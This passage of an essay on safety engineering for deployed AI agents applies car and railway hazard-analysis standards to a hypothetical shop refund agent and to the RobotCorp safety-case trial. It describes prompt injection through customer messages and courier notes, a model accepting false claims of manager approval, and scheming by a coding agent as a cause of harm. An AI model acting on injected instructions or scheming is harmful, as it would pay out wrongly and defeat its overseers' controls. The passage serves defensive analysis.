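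The reviewers lacked a definition because nobody had published one, and the model's generality had little to do with it. Nearly every question in the table has an answer that somebody at Google could have written down in an afternoon. Whether the model had access to the web and whether the Android team was using it, for example, are ordinary facts about a deployment. The review therefore does not support the second premise.

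### What the sceptic can still claim

The sceptic is right that the analysis can't be complete, but neither can the analysis of a car, or even of the slow roadworks vehicle. Engineers analyse those anyway, so incompleteness is not a reason to give up. I see no reason in the sceptic's argument to expect a worse analysis for the calendar assistant, which has three tools and an independent check on each, than for a driverless taxi.

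The design intent of a general-purpose model is less specific than that of a car. When a parking brake releases by itself, it has clearly malfunctioned, because its definition states when it should release. A chatbot's definition might state only that it gives helpful answers. If it gives a chemistry student an accurate answer that also helps a poisoner, it has arguably done what its makers specified. The ISO 26262 meaning of "hazard", which requires a malfunction, is therefore of little use here, and the broader railway meaning in EN 50126 works better.

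A model's developer may also discover an ability months after release, whereas a car maker knows when it has added a function to a parking brake. Lee and colleagues add that fine-tuning or a new tool can change the risks again. A reasonable analysis can therefore go out of date within months, even if the company using the model has changed nothing. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep renewing the evidence, which is more work than a car maker faces after approving a brake.

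The sceptic's case is strongest for hazards that no single deployment contains. Someone planning an attack could put one harmless-looking question to a homework helper, another to a coding assistant and a third to a company's chatbot, all built on the same model. Each company could have defined its product carefully and still have no reason to notice. An update to the model could also introduce the same fault into thousands of products on the same day. Metrolinx deals with a smaller version of this problem by combining its projects' definitions into one for the whole railway. But a company that only uses a model cannot see the other products built on it. The developer can see more of them, though not those that run on copies of an openly released model. Its analysis also usually starts from a short list of dangerous capabilities.

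## What a definition for a deployed general-purpose model would contain

Suppose an online shop that sells clothes and household appliances uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent runs on a general-purpose model rented from an AI developer, handles 20,000 conversations a day, and can issue refunds of up to €200 without approval. The shop's engineers could copy nearly every field of a scoping definition from the car and railway rules.

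The following table is their first draft. "Rail law" means the European Commission's Regulation 402/2013.

| Field | Requirement it copies | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rail law: system objective | Answer customers' questions about their orders, and refund those who are entitled to it under the shop's returns policy |
| Configuration | ISO 26262: elements inside the boundary | Model: version 4, with version 3 as a fallback. Instructions: version 12. Tools: look up an order, issue a refund, pass the conversation to staff. Permissions: see everything in the customer's account; issue refunds of up to €200 |
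| Functions offered | ISO 26262: functions and operating modes | F1: answer questions about an order. F2: issue a refund. F3: pass the conversation to staff |
| Functions possible but not offered | ISO 21448: reasonably foreseeable misuse (the nearest match) | Advice on whether a product is safe; legal advice; promises of compensation |
| Users and others affected | Rail law: human elements | Customers; 40 service staff; people who share a customer's account or home |
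| Inputs | Rail law: functional inputs | Trusted: instructions, order records. Untrusted: customers' messages and photos, couriers' notes |
| Outputs and actions | Rail law: functional outputs | Messages to customers; refund requests to the payment service; handovers to staff |
| Environment | ISO 26262 and rail law: operating environment | A website in English, French and Polish; 20,000 conversations a day, rising to 60,000 after Christmas; staff on duty from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.; consumer law |
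| Controls inside the boundary | Rail law: existing safety measures | A program rejects any refund above €200 and any refund for an order outside the customer's account |
| Controls outside the boundary | Rail law: barriers | The payment service stops automatic refunds once they reach €60,000 in a day |
| Assumptions | Rail law: assumptions that limit the risk assessment | A1: the person who logs in is the account holder. A2: the payment service confirms each refund within 5 seconds. A3: the instructions match the current returns policy. A4: the developer doesn't change the model without changing its version number |
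| Exclusions | Metrolinx: scope of the system hazard analysis | Theft of the model, because only its developer can prevent it; faults in the bank's own systems, because the bank analyses them |
| Period of validity | ISO 26262: change management | Three months, or until the shop changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions, languages or returns policy |

### Choosing the entries

As with power steering, a vague purpose would hide failures: an agent that "handles refund requests" might pay everyone who asked.

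An employee can change this agent's behaviour by editing a paragraph of its instructions, whereas a parking brake keeps the same motors for years, so the instructions need a version number as much as the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A shop that rented the model would write its own instructions, so it couldn't count on the same improvement.

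The engineers also have to name the fallback model, because it may answer some questions instead of the main model. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards automatically send many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. If the shop tested only the main model, it would miss the answers customers receive when their queries are rerouted.

The row for functions that are possible but not offered has no close equivalent in ISO 26262, because a component such as a parking brake can't perform unrelated tasks such as giving legal advice. No one could list every such function, so the engineers need a rule for what to include. They might include any topic that customers are likely to raise while discussing an order and where a mistake by the agent could hurt someone. A month of the shop's old chat records would probably supply most of the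 entries.

A language model's inputs need more care than a brake's. A false speed message can make a brake respond wrongly, but it can't change the brake's instructions. A language model receives its instructions, the customer's words and the courier's notes all as text, so it may treat a sentence in a note as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. Separating trusted from untrusted inputs shows engineers where to look for it. They should also check the trusted column, because an order record may include delivery instructions that the customer typed.

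In the environment row, the number of conversations matters most. Even a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would occur twice a day at this shop, or about 730 times a year.

The engineers can classify controls using a distinction from the European Commission, which calls a risk control measure outside the system under assessment a *barrier*. The limit in the payment service is a barrier. If 5% of conversations lead to a refund, averaging €40, the shop pays out €40,000 on a normal day. If the agent paid €200 in every conversation, the shop would pay out €4 million a day without the barrier and €60,000 with it.

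Two rows of the table show a problem with this barrier. After Christmas, conversations triple and legitimate refunds would reach about €120,000 a day, but the payment service would block half of them. The finance department chose a sensible limit for ordinary days, and the engineers might not have noticed the conflict if they hadn't written both figures in the same document.

Each exclusion includes a reason, so a reviewer can disagree with it. The period of validity needs a reason too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask a developer to justify how long its safety case remains valid, and that the developer explain in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The shop could state that its three-month period ends early if, for example, there are ten wrong refunds in a week.

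### Five hazards and two boundaries

To find hazards, the engineers ask what happens if the agent omits each function, performs it wrongly, or performs it too often. They then ask what happens if each assumption is false. They use the broader railway meaning of a hazard and count a serious loss of money or privacy as an accident. The following table lists five of the resulting hazards, and its last column shows what would happen to each if the engineers drew the boundary around the model alone.

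| Hazard | How it could arise | Entries that reveal it | With only the model inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the agent refunds somebody who isn't entitled to it | A message or note falsely states that a manager has approved the refund | F2; untrusted inputs | Partly remains: the model may accept the claim, but no money moves |
| H2: the agent pays a refund twice | The payment service takes 10 seconds to confirm, so the agent tries again | F2; A2 | Vanishes |
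| H3: the agent reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner | The two still share an account, and the former partner asks where a parcel is going | F1; A1; people who share an account | Vanishes |
| H4: the agent tells a customer that a dangerous heater is safe | The customer mentions a burning smell while asking about a return | Functions possible but not offered | Remains |
| H5: the agent refuses refunds that the shop owes | The shop extends its return period, but nobody updates the instructions | F2; A3 | Vanishes |

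Three hazards drop out of the analysis because the model does nothing wrong in any of them. In H3, it receives an address and a question and answers accurately. The mistakes are the permissions, which let the agent see everything in the account, and the assumption that only one person uses the account. In H5, the model follows its instructions. A developer could test the model extensively without finding either hazard.

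Accepting a false claim of authority (H1) is a hazard of the model for the developer, but when the boundary moves to the shop's system, it becomes one possible cause of a wrong refund. A brake fault changes role in much the same way between a supplier and a train builder. The shop also has other ways to prevent the loss, and could, for example, require the warehouse to record the returned parcel before the payment service accepts the refund.

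The shop can make a rough estimate of H1 from published tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 99.79% against prompt injections in material from third parties, up from 96.23%. Suppose 1% of the shop's conversations contain such an attack, and each attack gets one attempt:

- 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 attacks a day
- 200 × 0.0021 = 0.42 successful attacks a day, or about three a week

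At €200 each, the shop would lose just under €600 a week. Its real losses would probably be lower, because OpenAI used an automated attacker designed to find weaknesses, and most dishonest customers are less skilled.

This average could be misleading, however. In rail law, the European Commission defines a *systematic failure* as one that occurs repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs. If somebody found wording that always worked and posted it online, thousands of people could use it the same day, and only the payment service's limit would then prevent a very large loss.

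H4 is much rarer but could kill somebody. If one conversation in 2,000 mentions a possible danger, the agent handles ten such conversations a day, or 3,650 a year. If it wrongly reassured one in 1,000 of these customers, three or four people a year would keep using a dangerous product. The engineers could require the agent to tell these customers to unplug the product and then pass them to staff, but they would then see from the environment row that nobody is on duty at night.

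H2 exposes a gap in the draft, because "refunds of up to €200" could mean €200 per refund or per order. The program inside the boundary checks each refund separately, so it would accept two €150 refunds for the same order. The engineers should change the permission to a total of €200 per order and update the program to match.

### The RobotCorp trial

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise on a larger scale. A fictional company, RobotCorp, builds robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants the robots' software to be written by a coding agent that uses Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial, which also covered a second scenario.

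The team first considered deploying Gemini 2.5 for general use throughout the company. It hoped to rely on DeepMind's published safety case for the model, but found objections it couldn't answer. It then restricted the agent to the product development team and redefined the system to include more of the company's processes and the robots' surroundings. Barrett and colleagues report that this new definition made an "unmakeable case" feasible, because the team could now add controls in the wider system. For example, a robot with fixed physical limits can protect people from bad code, no matter who wrote it.

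The boundary in the final definition contains the model, RobotCorp's *scaffold* (the software that runs the model as an agent) and its permissions. It also contains the controls that check the agent's code, the robots' safety features, and the monitoring of other company systems. The environment includes the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law, the person who makes the decision, and the base model as DeepMind supplies it. RobotCorp relies on the base model but vouches only for its own configured version.

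The main claim is that the agent has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divides this probability among three kinds of cause:

| Cause | Share of the probability | Where RobotCorp analyses it |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the agent | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
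| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

The claim covers updates during the three months, provided RobotCorp validates the agent again after any change to the model version, scaffold or permissions. Until it has done so, the agent can propose code changes but can't add code to RobotCorp's products. This is a good rule because some work can continue after a model change, and the company has a reason to finish the new tests quickly.

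The team measures harm over the whole lifetime of the robots whose software the agent helped to write, so a robot built in the second month might injure somebody ten years later. The three-month period therefore seems to limit when the agent may write code, not when the harm may occur. A real definition should make this explicit.

The exclusions are also open to question. When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisation, they noticed that they had not considered an AI that helps a malicious outsider gain access. Their case also leaves misuse to another document. They accept that this is reasonable for a research exercise but might be a failure in a real case.

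No real company has used this definition. The team had not gathered evidence for the new controls, and nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The decision also changed, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the controls. The trial therefore shows that a team can write such a definition and that the definition can change the design, but not that the agent would be safe.

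### Two linked documents

RobotCorp could not reuse DeepMind's safety case, partly because DeepMind had argued that its model was safe inside Google, with Google's oversight, which a customer that buys the model doesn't receive. The harm thresholds also differed by a factor of 100, based on the outside reviewers' assumption that DeepMind's case concerned losses above $1 billion.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers justify the safety of the model as a component and state the conditions under which the justification holds. They cite as precedents the safety manual of IEC 61508, the assumptions of use in ISO 26262, and the application conditions of EN 50129. They also ask developers to describe how the model can fail and to link test results to an identified configuration.

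Under this recommendation, the refund agent would need two documents. The developer would write a definition of the model that gives the exact version and any fallback, the types of input and output, the languages tested, the safeguards included, the known failures, and the conditions of use. The shop would write a definition of the deployment that covers the fields in the first table and responds to each of the developer's conditions. The following conditions are invented.

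| Developer's condition | Reason | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| D1: a program separate from the model must check every payment | The model may accept a false claim of authority | Closed: the program checks the amount, the account and the warehouse's record of the return |
| D2: the customer must not give the model data that the user isn't allowed to see | The model may repeat anything in its input | Open: the agent can still see addresses. The shop will remove them |
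| D3: the customer must not rely on the model to judge whether a product is safe | The model may give wrong advice confidently | Open: the agent passes these cases to staff during the day, but the shop still needs a night service |
| D4: the customer must repeat its tests when the model or fallback changes | Test results apply only to one version | Closed: the shop runs 2,000 old conversations through each new version |

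Each company writes down what it can know, so the developer doesn't need to know about heaters to write D3, and the shop doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. The developer also writes D3 only once for all its customers, which takes much less work than leaving each of them to discover the same weaknesses.

Information also has to travel in the other direction. If the shop discovers wording that reliably produces wrong refunds, it should tell the developer, and the developer should warn its other customers. European rail law has a similar rule for inadequate safety measures, and such a rule for general-purpose models would help with hazards that affect many products at once.

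A developer could abuse this arrangement by writing a condition such as "the customer must ensure that all outputs are correct". The shop can't ensure this across 20,000 conversations a day, so the condition would only shift the blame to the shop. Under EN 50129, engineers must link each condition to a hazard and make it possible to apply, which offers some protection. An independent party would still have to enforce these rules, as an assessor does for railways.

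### What current documents already contain

Developers already publish some of this information. The EU AI Act has a voluntary code of practice, and developers of the most advanced models who sign it must write a safety and security model report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they submit the report before release and update it as risks evolve. It covers how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators found. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the report must specify how the developer intends the model to operate.

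The developer's report is mainly about the model. The chapter that requires the report, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The shop's agent is an AI system, so the report would not define it.

Anthropic's system card, dated 1 September 2026, is the other document in the comparison below.

| Field | Model report under the EU code | Anthropic's system card |
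|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Partly: the model's intended behaviour | Partly: a general assistant, with prohibited uses in a separate policy |
| Configuration | Partly: the model and its safeguards | Partly: the model, two sets of safeguards and the snapshots tested |
| Functions | Partly: behaviour and capabilities relevant to systemic risks | Partly: results for many tasks, including coding, office work and health care |
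| Users and others affected | Partly: society as a whole | Partly: some groups, such as children and people at risk of self-harm |
| Inputs, outputs and actions | Partly: behaviour relevant to systemic risks | Partly: text output, and attacks through code, computers and web browsers |
| Environment | No particular customer's | Mainly Anthropic's own products and tests |
| Controls | The developer's | The developer's |
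| Assumptions | No particular customer's | No separate section |
| Exclusions | No particular customer's | No separate section |
| Period of validity | Partly: updates as risks evolve | No separate section |

Anthropic describes the configuration especially well. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. Anthropic states which of the two each test used, so the shop, which would rent Fable, can avoid relying on a result for Mythos.

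Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. This is the weakness behind H1, so the shop might choose Opus for its agent or add a stronger check on refunds. Anthropic also warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language. The shop should therefore test H4 in Polish as well as in English.

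Other figures are harder to use. OpenAI builds its benchmark of challenging conversations from cases that its earlier models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also runs these tests without some of the safeguards in its products. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but they mean the shop needs its own tests to estimate how often its agent would wrongly reassure the owner of a faulty heater.

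A second part of the EU code, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, comes closer to a list of conditions. Under it, developers keep up-to-date documentation that meets Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act. Annex XII covers information for companies that build a model into their own systems, such as the model's intended tasks and the formats it accepts. This information would help the shop complete the configuration and input rows.

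Individual developers also impose their own conditions. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring from anyone who uses its Fable models, so the shop would have to check its own privacy policy before choosing one. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits some uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. A railway engineer would recognise these as conditions but want to know which hazard each one controls and who has to show that the customer has met it.

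Together, these documents supply much of the developer's part of the definition. They rightly omit most of the deployer's part, because only the shop knows its returns policy and its staff's working hours. The developer's most useful next step would be to collect the conditions and known failures in one place, so that customers don't have to search for them in a system card of more than 200 pages.

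### Would the definition last, and would it exclude anything?

One objection is that the definition would be obsolete within weeks, and developers do work quickly. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came only ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, followed by *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. At this pace, at least one new model would usually come out while a three-month definition was in force.

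But a new release doesn't force the shop to switch. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, reports that the model has its own identifier and that Anthropic will retire it no sooner than 9 November 2027. If that is correct, the shop could use the same version for a year. It would still depend on A4, the assumption that the developer doesn't change the model without changing its version number. The shop therefore needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and a daily test to detect unannounced ones.

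When the shop switches models, most of the definition stays the same, including the customers, the payment service, the returns policy and the untrusted inputs. The configuration changes, and perhaps also the functions that are possible but not offered. Of the five hazards, the engineers would mainly have to test H1 and H4 again, and check whether the new model repeats slow refunds more often. H3 and H5 depend on the shop's accounts and policies.

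Small changes are harder to manage because an employee might edit the instructions every week without any single edit seeming to justify a new analysis. The shop could assess the combined effect of the edits, as European rail law requires for changes to a railway, and require a full review after every tenth edit and every change of model.

The evidence about a model can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra three times in September 2026, and one revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. So the shop should record the date of any document it relies on, as well as the model's version.

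The objection is fair for a company that always uses the newest model, adds tools every few days and never freezes a configuration, because its definition would often be wrong. Such a company could copy RobotCorp's rule and let a changed agent propose refunds, but not pay them, until the agent passes the tests. If staff then had to approve most refunds because the agent changed so often, the company would know it was changing the agent faster than it could check the changes.

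Another objection is that the definition of a general-purpose product would be too broad to exclude anything. The refund agent is easy to define because it has three tools and one purpose. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything". No task is clearly outside that purpose, and the list of functions would be endless.

As with the calendar assistant, though, the permissions could exclude many actions. For a product like this, the developer could write a separate definition for each set of permissions, such as reading email, sending email and spending money. Each user would choose a set, and the developer would analyse the actions it allows. This would work much better for payments than for conversation.
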